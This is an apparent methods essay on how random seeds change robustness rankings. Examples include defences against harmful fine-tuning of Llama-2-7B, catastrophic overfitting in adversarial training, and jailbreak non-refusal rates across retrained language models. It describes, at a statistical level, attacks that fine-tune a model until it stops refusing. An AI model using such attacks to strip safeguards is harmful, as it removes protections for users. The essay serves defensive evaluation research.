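Windmann and colleagues traced the outlier to the hyperparameter search, which selected settings by their error on clean validation data. At seed 1001, 14 settings for PatchTST were within 3% of the best, and four of them combined a wide network with a large training step. Degradation averaged 2.388 for these four, with spikes as the worst fault, and 1.332 for the other ten, with noise as the worst fault. On clean test data, the two groups had almost equal average errors (0.340 and 0.336). The search happened to select one of the four fragile settings at seed 1001 and a more robust one at each of the other seeds. Part of the apparent seed effect is therefore a difference between configurations, which the search could not detect because it did not measure errors under faults.

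## When does the seed change which training method looks more robust?

Changing the seed can reverse the robustness ranking of two training methods, as it can for architectures. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) reports every run's score for two defences against harmful fine-tuning. In this attack, someone obtains a language model's weights and trains the model on harmful questions and answers until it stops refusing. The developer applies the defence before release to make this training slower or less effective.

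RepNoise, the older defence, uses noise to erase harmful knowledge or hinder training on it. Nguyen and colleagues developed BECON, which alters the model so that small steps of harmful training barely reduce its error on harmful examples. They applied each defence to Llama-2-7B, then attacked the defended models by training them on harmful data, varying the number of passes through the data and the step size. The harmful score is the percentage of answers to 699 malicious questions that a moderation model flags as harmful, so lower is better.

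The main results used one seed to save computation. RepNoise scored much lower than BECON in two settings, one with 20 passes and one with training steps five times the default size. The researchers ran both settings with three seeds, the first of which produced the main results.

| Setting and method | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 passes, RepNoise | 15.74 | 44.35 | 36.91 | 32.33 | 14.84 |
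| 20 passes, BECON | 27.47 | 24.61 | 24.57 | 25.55 | 1.66 |
| Larger steps, RepNoise | 9.63 | 46.21 | 42.20 | 32.68 | 20.06 |
| Larger steps, BECON | 34.33 | 33.05 | 32.90 | 33.43 | 0.79 |

Only the first seed favoured RepNoise. With either of the others, the main results would have shown BECON ahead in both settings.

The three seeds don't establish the opposite order either. At 20 passes, the means differ by 6.8 points, with a standard error of √(14.84²/3 + 1.66²/3), or 8.6 points. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from three RepNoise scores, so the 95% interval is wide, from about 30 points in RepNoise's favour to 43 in BECON's. With larger steps, RepNoise's mean is 0.75 points lower, with a standard error of 11.6.

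There is better evidence that RepNoise varies more than BECON. If both defences had the same spread and normally distributed scores, standard deviations this unequal would occur about 2.5% of the time at 20 passes and 0.3% with larger steps. BECON's small spread could come entirely from chance on individual questions, which can contribute up to 1.9 points.

RepNoise's runs may differ mainly in how long the defence holds. With the first seed, its score was 15.74 after 20 passes and 43.35 after 50. The other two runs were already near 43.35 after 20 passes. If so, the seed matters most for attacks just strong enough to break some runs and not others. After 100 passes, both defences scored above 50 with the first seed, which leaves less room for such differences.

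The published scores don't separate the effects of the developer's training and the attacker's training, so the variation could come from either or both. In Fraser and colleagues' experiments, changing only the fine-tuning seed moved the harmfulness score by up to 9 points. The results in the two settings also may not be independent. RepNoise's lowest score came from the first seed in both, as one would expect if the researchers attacked the same unusually resistant model twice.

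### Repeating only the unwelcome results

BECON had the lower (better) score in seven of the 11 distinct attack settings in the main results, and RepNoise did in the other four. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the two settings where RepNoise led by the most, but none of the seven where BECON led. They describe the repeated settings as the two where RepNoise did better, but RepNoise also led by 6.9 points at 50 passes and by 2.4 points at a still larger step size.

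A team favours its own method if it repeats only the comparisons that method loses, even if it does every repetition properly. Suppose two methods are equally good, and the team trains each one once. If its own method wins, the team reports that result. If its own method loses, the team trains each method twice more and reports the average of all three runs. The extra runs turn about 30% of the losses into wins, so the team's method wins 65% of the time instead of 50%.

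The bias arises because the team keeps lucky wins but reruns unlucky losses. If the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 15 points, as it does for RepNoise and BECON at 20 passes, the team's method appears to lead by 4 points on average.

Nguyen and colleagues published the individual scores, explained why they had repeated these settings, and left the original results in the main tables. They also did not repeat every loss. Booster, another defence, beat BECON by up to 3.15 points in five of the six settings that varied the number of passes, and these results also rest on one seed. Repeating BECON's wins might even have enlarged them, if the first seed was lucky for RepNoise throughout, but nobody can tell without those runs. Choosing the settings before seeing any results, or repeating a random sample of wins and losses, would have avoided the bias.

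*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) also repeats only some of its experiments, but the choice of which to repeat doesn't depend on which method won. The researchers trained both ordinary and robust MNIST networks with five seeds each. They found little variation between seeds and then used one seed per network on CIFAR-10, which assumes that seeds matter as little there as on MNIST. They also judged the variation between seeds partly by comparing it with the variation between images, although the relevant comparison for training methods is with the difference between the methods.

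### Runs that suddenly lose their robustness

For some training methods, the scores fall into two widely separated groups. The best-known example is single-step adversarial training, also called fast adversarial training. FGSM, the basic single-step attack, moves each pixel by the permitted amount in the direction that should increase the network's error. PGD, a stronger attack, takes several smaller steps and recalculates the direction each time. During training, a network sometimes suddenly becomes vulnerable to PGD while still resisting FGSM. *Fast is better than free* (2020) named this catastrophic overfitting.

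Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked the collapse in a CIFAR-10 network. Within 100 training batches, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. Robust accuracy appeared to rise to 86% under a weaker, three-step attack. An experimenter who relied on either of the last two measures would think the network had improved.

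Some methods collapse in every run and others in none. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports results for five seeds on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Plain FGSM training ended with 0.00% robust accuracy in all five runs, while training with ten-step PGD reached 50.48%, with a standard deviation of 0.20 points. The seed matters most for methods between these extremes, where it can determine whether a run collapses.

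Researchers have proposed many remedies, such as adding random noise to the training perturbations and adjusting the size of the attack step (*SORA*, 2026). Pan started from a single-step method that penalizes differences between the network's outputs for original and perturbed images, and added two remedies that use a running average of the weights. The first, a continuous pull, moves the weights towards this average whenever the current and averaged networks disagree too much. The second, a guard, resets the weights to the average if robust accuracy on separate validation images falls more than 8 points below its best value. Pan measured the following robust accuracies with AutoAttack at ε = 8/255.

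| Method | Robust accuracy of each run (%) | Mean (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | about 50.7, about 50.7, 7.57, 7.48 | 29.1 | 24.9 |
| Continuous pull | 50.45, 50.29, 50.39, 7.14, 50.11 | 41.7 | 19.3 |
| Guard | 50.19, 50.40, 50.61, 50.60 | 50.45 | 0.20 |

### Why a mean and standard deviation mislead here

Without a remedy, no run scored within 20 points of the 29.1% mean. An interval of two standard deviations around the mean would extend from −21% to 79%, but accuracy can't be negative and no run exceeded 51%. The mean depends mainly on how many runs happened to collapse. If half of all runs collapse, a three-seed study would report an average near 51%, 36%, 22% or 7.5%, with probabilities of 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8 respectively.

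A small standard deviation across a few runs doesn't rule out collapses. The first three runs listed for the continuous pull average 50.38%, with a standard deviation of only 0.08 points, but the fourth fell to 7.14%. An experimenter who had stopped after three runs would have called the method stable.

The choice of summary can also change which method looks better. LIET, a competing fast method, averaged 49.99% over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points. Pan's method without a remedy beat this average by about 0.7 points in two runs and fell short by more than 42 in the other two. LIET's average is 21 points higher, but counting only the runs in which Pan's method didn't fail would put Pan's method slightly ahead. A single run of each could favor either method.

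Even rare collapses can change which method has the better average. Suppose surviving runs score 50.7%, collapsed runs score 7.5%, and a share q of runs collapses. The mean is then 50.7 − 43.2q, and the standard deviation is approximately 43.2 × √(q(1 − q)). If one run in ten collapses, the mean is 46.4% and the standard deviation is 13 points. A stable method that always scores 48% would have a better average, but it would score lower in nine out of ten single-run comparisons.

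Published tables often give only the mean and standard deviation, but a reader can sometimes estimate the scores of individual runs from them. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) tested more than twenty adversarial training methods with three seeds each. One of them, ELLE, averaged 32.46% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points. The best average for any method was 50.49%. If none of ELLE's runs exceeded about 50.5%, two must have scored between 43% and 50.5% and the third between 3% and 4%. Pan and Yao attribute the spread to catastrophic overfitting and sensitivity to the random starting point.

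Some attacks reveal a collapse more clearly than others. Under ten-step PGD, the same ELLE networks averaged 50.74% with a standard deviation of only 3.46 points. Testing with this attack alone would have missed most of the difference.

The rule for choosing the final network also matters. In this benchmark, plain FGSM training reached 37.28% with a standard deviation of 0.30 points, far above the 0.00% in the 2020 experiment. Pan and Yao averaged the weights during training and kept the checkpoint with the highest validation robustness, which can preserve some of the robustness from before a collapse. When Pan repeated plain FGSM training under the benchmark's protocol, all three runs still collapsed, between passes 19 and 21. The small standard deviation therefore shows that the final networks were similar, but it doesn't show that training was stable.

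Results can also split into two groups outside robustness research, as *Below the Noise Floor* (2026) found when training small language models to imitate larger ones. For one method, three seeds gave a standard deviation of 48.7, which the paper treats as a sign of high variance rather than a precise estimate. RepNoise's results might also split this way, since its defence held in one run and largely failed in two, but three scores are too few to distinguish two groups from one wide spread.

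### Crediting a remedy for the runs that survived

Pan credits the guard with preventing collapse because none of the four guarded runs collapsed, while two of the four unguarded runs did. These counts are weak evidence that the guard works. If it had no effect and two of the eight runs were going to collapse, both would be in the unguarded group 21% of the time. Pan also notes that seeing no collapses in four guarded runs is compatible with a collapse rate of up to 53%.

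The individual runs provide better evidence, but only for one of the rescues. Pan trained the same seed with two thresholds for the guard, and the two runs were identical up to pass 18. With an 8-point threshold, the guard reset the weights in time and the network finished at 50.61%. With a 10-point threshold, the guard reacted one pass later and the network finished at 7.94%. Since only the threshold differed, the timely reset caused the better result in this case.

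With seed 1, the run collapsed to 7.57% without the guard and reached 50.40% with it. But the guard never fired, so it never reset the weights and cannot have rescued the run. Something else must have differed between the two executions. Pan found that adding measurements during training changed which seeds collapsed, because the measurements altered the sequence of random numbers. Seven runs with more sensitive guards also survived, which supports the method, but four unguarded runs are too few to show how often a guard is needed.

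For results like these, an experimenter can report how many runs collapsed and give the scores of the remaining runs separately. This requires a definition of collapse that doesn't depend on the final comparison. Under Pan's definition, a run collapses if its robust accuracy on validation images falls by more than 30 points in one pass and stays below 10% for the next three, while its accuracy under FGSM remains above 30%. Even this definition would miss the unguarded run with seed 1, whose robustness stayed high on the validation images but disappeared on the test images.

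Discarding collapsed runs as failed training and rerunning them with new seeds would also be selective repetition. It would make Pan's method without a remedy appear to reach 50.7% every time, although two of its four runs ended below 8%.

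## If only one model is deployed, does variation between seeds matter?

A person who talks to a chatbot uses one trained model, which the developer can attack before release, so it doesn't matter to them whether other runs would have been weaker. Le and Cao acknowledge this objection in their own field, where a verifier's proof applies to one specific network and not to its architecture. Developers can also benefit from the variation by training several models and releasing the best. *We need to talk about random seeds* counts this among the safe uses of seeds, and 12 of the 85 language-processing articles it reviews did this. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on post-training a family of open language models, describes fine-tuning models of two sizes with several seeds and keeping the best single run for each size.

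The objection is right about the deployed model, but most robustness studies also make claims about architectures or training methods.

### A model and its configuration

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, separate a trained artifact from the procedure that produced it. They retrained the language model BERT 25 times, because most published findings about it came from a few downloadable copies. In their notation, L(s) is the score that the model from seed s would get on an unlimited supply of test inputs. The score of the procedure is the average over seeds:

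θ = E[L(S)]

Testing one model estimates its L(s), and more test inputs make that estimate more precise. If the score is used to estimate θ instead, it has an additional error, L(s) − θ, which is the run effect from the additive model and doesn't shrink with more inputs. In Chang and colleagues' jailbreak experiment, each model gave about 64,000 answers, so the limited number of answers could have added at most about 0.2 points of error to the model's average non-refusal rate. The same rate had a standard error of 3.44 points as an estimate of the average for the model's pretraining dataset.

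A single-seed study can therefore establish that a particular model withstands a particular attack on, say, 62% of inputs. Someone choosing between two finished models needs only that figure for each. But a claim that an architecture or training method improves robustness is about θ, the quantity that matters to readers who will train their own models.

Even if only the best run is released, comparing two released models doesn't establish which method is better. Reimers and Gurevych demonstrated this in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions About Machine Learning Approaches* (2018), using seven text-labelling tasks, such as finding names in news articles. For each task, they trained 100,000 copies of one network with different seeds and randomly assigned half to "approach A" and half to "approach B". Since the approaches were identical, a valid comparison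 at the 5% level should find a significant difference about 5% of the time. Comparisons of single runs found one in 11% to 34% of cases, depending on the task.

They then picked the best of 50 runs for each approach on separate development data and compared only the winners on the test set. The winners still differed significantly in 9% to 29% of cases. For English names, the rate stayed near 21% when the number of runs increased from 50 to 100. The significance test was not at fault, since two selected models can really differ, but such a difference doesn't show that one approach is better. *We need to talk about random seeds* recommends this kind of comparison to find out which architecture yields the best model. It can show which of the two selected models is better, but here both approaches had the same best obtainable model.

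### The bias in choosing the best run

Suppose a developer trains ten models, each with a true robust accuracy of 50%, and measures each one with a standard error of 2 points. Some scores will be too high by chance, and the developer will pick the highest. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, calculated that the highest of ten such estimates exceeds the true value by 1.54 standard errors on average. The chosen model would appear to reach about 53%, 3 points above its true accuracy. With three models the bias is 0.85 standard errors, and with two it is 0.56.

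Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the average bias is never negative, meaning that the chosen model's score is, on average, at least as high as its true value. The chosen model's score is at least as high as the truly best model's score. The best model's score equals its true value on average, and that true value is at least as high as the chosen model's.

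If the models really do differ, the one with the highest score also tends to be better than average. In the following table, the standard error is still 2 points, the true values are assumed to be normally distributed, and each lead is measured against the average run.

| True standard deviation between runs (points) | Apparent lead of the best of ten (points) | True lead (points) | Correlation between scores on two test sets |
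|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 5.5 | 0.8 |

The last column shows how strongly the models' scores would correlate with their scores on a second, equally large set of inputs. The true lead is the apparent lead multiplied by this correlation. A developer can therefore check whether selecting among runs is worthwhile by scoring the same runs on two sets of inputs.

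Only errors that differ between models cause the bias. If the test images happen to be unusually hard for every model, all ten scores fall together and the ranking stays the same.

A model's score on inputs that played no part in choosing it is free of selection bias. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) took the same precaution throughout the development of a language model, keeping one set of tasks out of all decisions. Most gains on the other tasks carried over to the held-out tasks.

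Testing a selected model's robustness also requires attacks that weren't used to select it. The model that best resists a fixed list of jailbreak prompts may be vulnerable to other attacks. A weak attack can even favour the worst model. In Pan's experiment, a developer who selected by the three-step attack would have preferred the collapsing network to sound ones. The final test should use a stronger attack than the selection did, preferably one adapted to the chosen model.

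### Jordan's argument about accuracy

Jordan argues that selecting the best seed does almost nothing to improve the ordinary accuracy of fully trained image classifiers. Across the 60,000 CIFAR-10 runs described earlier, accuracy averaged 94.42%, and some seeds exceeded 95%. But the run that did best on one half of the test images was no better than average on the other half.

The explanation is that a run's errors on different images are nearly independent. For example, 36.2% of the runs classified one difficult image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If success on one were unrelated to success on the other, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.83% did. When this holds for nearly all pairs of images, a run that does well on some images has no advantage on the rest. Jordan uses this to estimate how much the runs truly differ:

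true variance ≈ observed variance − (1/n²) × Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

n is the number of test images, and pᵢ is the share of runs that misclassify image i. The subtracted term is the variance that independent errors would cause. On CIFAR-10, this was nearly all of the observed variance.

Independent runs disagree on difficult images because, taken together, they are well calibrated. Among images that 30% to 40% of the networks label as cats, about 30% to 40% are cats. Each run gets some of these right and others wrong. For two-class tasks, Jordan proves that this calibration produces a test-set variance of about e/(2n), where e is the error rate and n is the number of test images, even if all runs are equally good. With an error rate of 10% and 10,000 test images, the standard deviation is about 0.22 percentage points.

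The argument depends on stable training. After only four passes through the data, the accuracy of Jordan's networks had a standard deviation of 0.56 points, whereas independent errors alone would have produced only 0.22. Doubling the best step size raised the observed standard deviation slightly, from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but increased the estimated true variance fivefold.

Choosing the best of many seeds is more useful for some fine-tuned language models than for others. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) reported that the best of many runs scored substantially higher on validation data than the expected score of a single run. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to see whether such gains carry over to test data. For the smaller model, the 15% of seeds with the best validation scores beat the average on test data by only 0.09 points, so selecting among them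 mostly fits the validation data. For the larger model, the true differences between runs were much larger, as reported earlier, so selection is worthwhile.

Images unlike the training data are another exception, as the sketches mentioned earlier showed. But a run that did well on the sketches did not necessarily do well on other unfamiliar images. Accuracy on the sketches barely correlated with accuracy on ObjectNet, another collection unlike ImageNet (R² = 0.001). It correlated more strongly with accuracy on a third collection, which also contains many sketch-like images (R² = 0.14).

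### Does the argument carry over to robustness?

Le and Cao doubted that it would, because certified robustness varied much more than accuracy between their networks. To check, they split the 100 images of each dataset in half, counted the proofs for each network in each half, and calculated the correlation between the two counts across the ten networks. The last column below gives an estimate of the true standard deviation, calculated from their figures with the same reliability formula that Chang and colleagues applied to split sets of answers.

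| Dataset | ε | Correlation between halves | Estimated true standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 98.9% | 22.2 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 98.6% | 28.8 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 96.6% | 20.3 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 83.4% | 5.7 |
| Mars frost | 0.0005 | 41.6% | 3.8 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 31.1% | 4.1 |
| Mars frost | 0.0007 | 45.5% | 5.0 |
| Mars frost | 0.0008 | 57.6% | 5.1 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 73.3% | 10.9 |

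On MNIST, a network with many proofs on one half of the images nearly always had many on the other half, so the networks really differ and Jordan's argument does not apply. Selecting the best seed would therefore work very well on MNIST, since a network chosen on one half would keep almost all of its lead on the other. Le and Cao consider such selection unlikely to work and also unsound, which it is if the developer reports the score that guided the choice.

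The same high correlation makes single-seed comparisons less reliable, because verifying more images does not remove real differences between runs. These differences can make one architecture look tens of points better than another.

When the correlation is low, choosing the best seed gains little, but much of the spread between seeds is measurement error, which testing on more inputs would reduce. On Mars frost at ε = 0.0006, the best of ten networks on 50 images would appear to lead the average by about 11 points, but its true lead would be about 3.5.

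The low correlations may be due more to the small number of images than to the networks. A share measured on 50 images can have a standard error of up to 7 points, enough to hide true differences of 4 or 5 points. If the estimate for ε = 0.0006 is right, two sets of 1,000 images would give a correlation of about 90% instead of 31.1%. Ten networks are also too few to measure a correlation precisely. The 95% interval around 31.1% runs from about −40% to 79%, while the interval around the lowest MNIST correlation runs from 86% to 99%. The Mars results are therefore compatible with large real differences or with none at some values of ε.

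Both halves came from the same dataset and were checked by the same verifier at the same ε. A network that is easy to verify would do well on both, even if its margins were no larger than those of the others. The MNIST correlations show that a lead would persist on similar images, but not that it would persist under a different attack.

Training for robustness may bring the runs closer to Jordan's case. In the single-step adversarial training experiments, chance on individual images could explain much of the spread in robust accuracy. The true standard deviation could then be as low as 0.3 points, which would leave little to gain from choosing among runs.

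### When the model is retrained or updated

A developer who retrains a model, to add data or correct a fault, gets a new draw from the distribution of results for that configuration. Suppose the developer had selected an MNIST network with a certified robustness of 95% at ε = 0.007. If the new run resembles those of Le and Cao, its expected score is 54%, with a standard deviation of 29 points. To reach 95% again, the developer would have to train several models and select the best.

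Keeping the lucky seed is no substitute for keeping the weights, since even the same-seed repeats of Chang and colleagues broke on different prompts.

How well old test results apply to a retrained model depends on which training stage the developer repeated. Chang and colleagues tested whether prompts that broke one model at least nine times in ten broke a second model as reliably. They did so 75.0% of the time when only the post-training seed had changed, 60.9% after a new pretraining run on the same data, and 58.7% when the data differed too. The most effective attack template also changed more often with a new pretraining run. Chang and colleagues conclude that each new pretraining run may need its own red-teaming (a fresh search for attacks that work), even if the data are the same.

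## How do repeated runs separate the effects, and how many are needed?

To test a claim about an architecture or a training method, an experimenter trains each configuration several times with different seeds and attacks every model in the same way. Scores within a configuration then differ only because of the seed, so their spread estimates the seed variance. If the average scores of two configurations differ by more than seed variance can explain, the choice of configuration must affect robustness.

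Attacking the models in the same way means using the same type and strength of attack, the same test inputs and the same rule for choosing the final checkpoint, all fixed before training. Using the same test inputs removes some noise, because inputs that are equally hard for every model don't affect the differences between the models.

### From a table of scores to variance components

The following robust accuracies, in per cent, are invented. Each architecture has four runs, and each run has its own seed.

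| Architecture | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Average | Variance between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 53 | 57 | 52 | 54 | 54 | 4.67 |
| B | 52 | 49 | 53 | 50 | 51 | 3.33 |
| C | 49 | 49 | 45 | 49 | 48 | 4.00 |

A single-seed study that happened to get the third run of each architecture would have put B ahead of A.

The last column gives three estimates of the seed variance σ². Their average is 4, so σ is about 2 points. The three averages (54, 51 and 48) have a variance of 9, but some of that is luck, because an average of four runs still varies with a variance of 4/4 = 1. Subtracting this leaves 8 as the estimate of τ², the variance between architectures, so τ is about 2.8 points. For k runs per configuration, the two estimates are

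σ² ≈ average of the variances within configurations

τ² ≈ variance of the configurations' averages − σ²/k

The second estimate can be negative if the averages are closer together than chance alone would usually put them. Experimenters then report zero, as *Memory or a Clock?* does. The estimate of σ² also includes measurement error. With 10,000 test images, random variation in whether each image is classified correctly would contribute at most 0.25 of the 4 in this example.

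Architecture accounts for 8/(8 + 4), or two thirds, of the variance of a single score. This estimate is very uncertain because it comes from only three architectures. If the effects are normally distributed, its 95% interval runs from 13% to 99%.

Comparing particular architectures is easier. The difference between two averages has a standard error of √(4/4 + 4/4), or 1.41 points. Because σ is estimated, the 95% interval extends 2.26 standard errors to each side rather than 1.96. A therefore leads C by 6 ± 3.2 points and B by 3 ± 3.2 points, so only the lead over C is distinguishable from zero. Making three comparisons also raises the chance of at least one false positive. Dividing the 5% error rate among them (the Bonferroni correction) widens the intervals to about ±4.1 points, which still leaves A ahead of C.

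### When runs can be paired

An experimenter can make a comparison more precise by giving both models in a pair some of the same luck. Suppose the first runs of A and B train on one random split of the data, the second runs on another, and so on. If a split that suits A also tends to suit B, the difference within each pair varies less. When both configurations have seed variance σ² and the paired scores have correlation r, the variance of the difference is

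2σ²(1 − r)

When runs are paired by seed, a correlation of 0.5 between the paired results halves the variance of their difference, so half as many runs give the same precision. If the correlation is zero, pairing gains nothing. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025), which tested paired seeds in an economic simulation, states the same condition.

Using the same seed number for two architectures doesn't create such a correlation, because the random numbers it generates play different roles in the two networks. The models must share something that affects them similarly. The data split is a good candidate, since the choice of training data was the largest source of variance in the experiments of Bouthillier and colleagues, and the initial weights usually contributed less than half as much. Data order is a weaker candidate, since the jailbreak models of Chang and colleagues agreed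 no better on which prompts to refuse when their pretraining runs used the same data order.

Pairing can make a comparison less precise when there are few runs, although Bouthillier and colleagues recommend it even in doubtful cases because they consider it harmless. A paired analysis of three pairs estimates the spread from three differences, whereas an unpaired analysis uses all six scores. If the paired scores are uncorrelated (r = 0), the paired 95% interval is on average 46% longer than the unpaired one with three pairs and 6% longer with ten. With three pairs, r must be a little over 0.5 before pairing helps. The appendix by Bouthillier and colleagues also overstates the benefit of pairing because it gives the standard deviation of an unpaired difference as σ_A + σ_B. For independent runs the variances add, so the standard deviation is √(σ_A² + σ_B²).

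For language models, the base model (the model a pretraining run produces) is often the most useful thing to share. An experimenter comparing two safety-training methods can apply both to each base model. If a base model's peculiarities raise or lower both scores equally, they cancel out when the scores are subtracted. In the models of Chang and colleagues, this would remove about 63% of the variance of the difference.

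But the cancellation may be incomplete. Chang and colleagues post-trained the same base models on two different sets of safety data. Failures to refuse individual jailbreak prompts correlated at only 0.558 between the two versions of a base model, compared with 0.985 when only the post-training seed changed. The correlation was 0.470 between versions that differed in both base model and safety data. A base model's strengths and weaknesses thus depend partly on the safety training it receives. These correlations concern individual prompts, so they don't show how much would cancel in the overall rate.

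### Two levels of training

Let V_pre be the variance due to the pretraining run and V_post the variance between post-training runs on the same base model. If an experimenter trains b base models and post-trains each one p times, the average score over all the models has variance

V_pre/b + V_post/(bp)

If a study post-trains each of b pretrained bases p times, it has bp models. Random variation in a post-training run affects only one model, so it averages out over all bp of them. Only more pretraining runs can average out the variation from pretraining, because each pretraining run affects all p models built on that base.

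Chang and colleagues first estimated V_post from the difference between two post-trained versions of the same base model. The averages of different base models vary by V_pre + V_post/2, because each average covers two versions, so they subtracted V_post/2 to get V_pre. Their published figures imply values of about 7.47 and 4.37 squared percentage points. The standard errors below are for a dataset's average non-refusal rate on jailbreak prompts, as scored by the main judge.

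| Pretraining runs | Post-training runs on each | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.44 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.99 |
| 1 | unlimited | 2.73 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.43 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.99 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.79 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.99 |

Three post-training runs on a single base model give a standard error of about 3.0 points, compared with 1.99 for three pretraining runs, and adding more post-training runs could not bring it below 2.7. Reaching 1 point takes twelve pretraining runs with one post-training run each. With seven or fewer pretraining runs, no number of post-training runs would be enough. Chang and colleagues tested at most three pretraining runs per dataset, so the last row is an extrapolation from the formula.

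The appendix of the same paper repeats the calculation for the second judge and for harmless prompts, where a refusal is a mistake.

| Prompts and judge | Standard error with one model (points) | Pretraining runs to reach 2 points | Pretraining runs to reach 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak, main judge | 3.44 | 3 | 12 |
| Jailbreak, second judge | 3.02 | 3 | 10 |
| Harmless, main judge | 4.51 | 6 | 19, each post-trained twice |

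By the formula, 21 pretraining runs with one post-training run each would also give a standard error of about 1 point on harmless prompts. Scores on these prompts vary more with the pretraining run (a standard deviation of 4.1 points) than with the post-training seed (1.9 points). A study that measures both jailbreak resistance and unnecessary refusals therefore needs enough runs for the more variable score.

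Even three pretraining runs per dataset allow only a rough comparison. The difference between two datasets' averages then has a standard error of 2.8 points, so the averages must differ by about 5.5 points to reach significance. The true difference between two randomly chosen datasets in this collection is typically slightly smaller, at about 5 points.

Fewer models are needed to identify which prompts tend to make models trained on a dataset fail. Chang and colleagues estimated how reliably the rates from one or more models represent the dataset's average rate on each prompt, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Reliability was 0.76 for one model, 0.86 for two from different pretraining runs, and 0.90 for three. Adding a second post-training run on each of the three base models raised it only to 0.92.

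### How many runs a comparison needs

The necessary number of runs depends on the smallest difference worth detecting, δ (delta), relative to the seed standard deviation σ. With n runs of each configuration, the difference between the averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). The usual 5% test calls a difference significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The observed difference varies around the true one and exceeds this threshold 80% of the time if the true difference is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. This 80% is the power of the test. Setting δ equal to 2.80σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives

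n = 2 × 2.80² × (σ/δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ/δ)²

This assumes that the experimenter knows σ. If they have to estimate it from the same runs, they need about one more run of each configuration, or two when n is very small.

| True difference | Runs of each configuration, σ known | Runs of each configuration, σ estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 63 | 64 |
| 1σ | 16 | 17 |
| 2σ | 4 | 6 |

With three runs of each configuration, a common choice, the power reaches 80% only for differences of about 3.1σ or more. A difference of 2σ would be significant less than half the time.

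The seed standard deviations from earlier sections give an idea of how many runs robustness studies need. These run counts are approximate because the standard deviations are themselves estimates.

| Score | σ (points) | Difference to detect (points) | Runs of each configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy after single-step adversarial training | 0.54 | 1 | 6 |
| Robust accuracy after single-step adversarial training | 0.54 | 0.5 | 20 |
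| Non-refusal rate, one model per pretraining run | 3.44 | 5 | 9 |
| Non-refusal rate, one model per pretraining run | 3.44 | 2 | 48 |
| Certified robustness after ordinary training, MNIST at ε = 0.007 | 28.9 | 10 | 133 |

Pairing can reduce these numbers considerably. If σ_D is the standard deviation of the difference within a pair, the number of pairs needed is 7.85 × (σ_D/δ)², plus about two when σ_D has to be estimated. To detect a 5-point difference between two safety-training methods, an experimenter would need 18 base models if each method had its own nine, but only about five if both methods used the same base models and the base models' effects cancelled completely.

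*Memory or a Clock?* used the pair formula to plan comparisons between two networks, one with memory and one without, that search for an object in a small grid world. In a pilot with three seeds, the network with memory led by 17 to 42 percentage points. After 30 seeds for each network, the study estimated that about ten pairs would be enough to detect a 10-point difference in the final success rate. Using a yes-or-no verdict on whether the network had learned the task would require about a hundred pairs. Random variation in the evaluation accounted for 76% of the variance in that verdict, because a small change in a score can move a run across the threshold. A study that labels each model "robust" or "not robust" is likely to lose information in the same way.

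More runs also didn't explain why the network with memory was ahead. In further experiments, a memory-free network of the same size came within 3.3 points of it when given the current time step as an input, so most of the apparent benefit of memory was that it let the network track time.

An experimenter who doesn't know σ in advance can start with a pilot. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests about ten seeds for a paired comparison, enough to estimate the standard deviation of the difference and put it into the formula. The result is rough, because a standard deviation estimated from ten runs is uncertain and the required number of runs depends on its square. If the pilot gives an estimate of 20 runs, the true requirement could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 67.

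These calculations also assume roughly normal scores. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, warn that when a test's assumptions fail, its real error rates can differ from the stated ones. Scores are clearly not normal for training methods that sometimes collapse, such as the single-step methods in Pan's experiments.

### What a few runs say about the spread

Three runs can give a useful average if σ is already known, but they estimate σ itself very imprecisely. If three normally distributed scores have a sample standard deviation of 1 point, the 95% interval for σ runs from 0.52 to 6.3 points. The table gives the limits for other numbers of runs, as multiples of the estimate. Its last column gives the chance that none of the runs shows a failure that affects one run in ten.

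| Runs | Lower limit | Upper limit | Chance of missing the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 32 | 81% |
| 3 | 0.52 | 6.3 | 73% |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.9 | 59% |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.8 | 35% |
| 30 | 0.80 | 1.3 | 4% |

A researcher would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing such a failure at least once.

A study with many configurations can estimate σ more precisely by pooling their variances, as in the table of invented scores. Twelve configurations with three runs each give 24 degrees of freedom for estimating a common σ, as many as 25 runs of one configuration. The 95% interval for σ is then 0.78 to 1.39 times the estimate. Pooling is misleading if the configurations differ in spread, as RepNoise and BECON probably do, because the pooled value would be too small for one and too large for the other.

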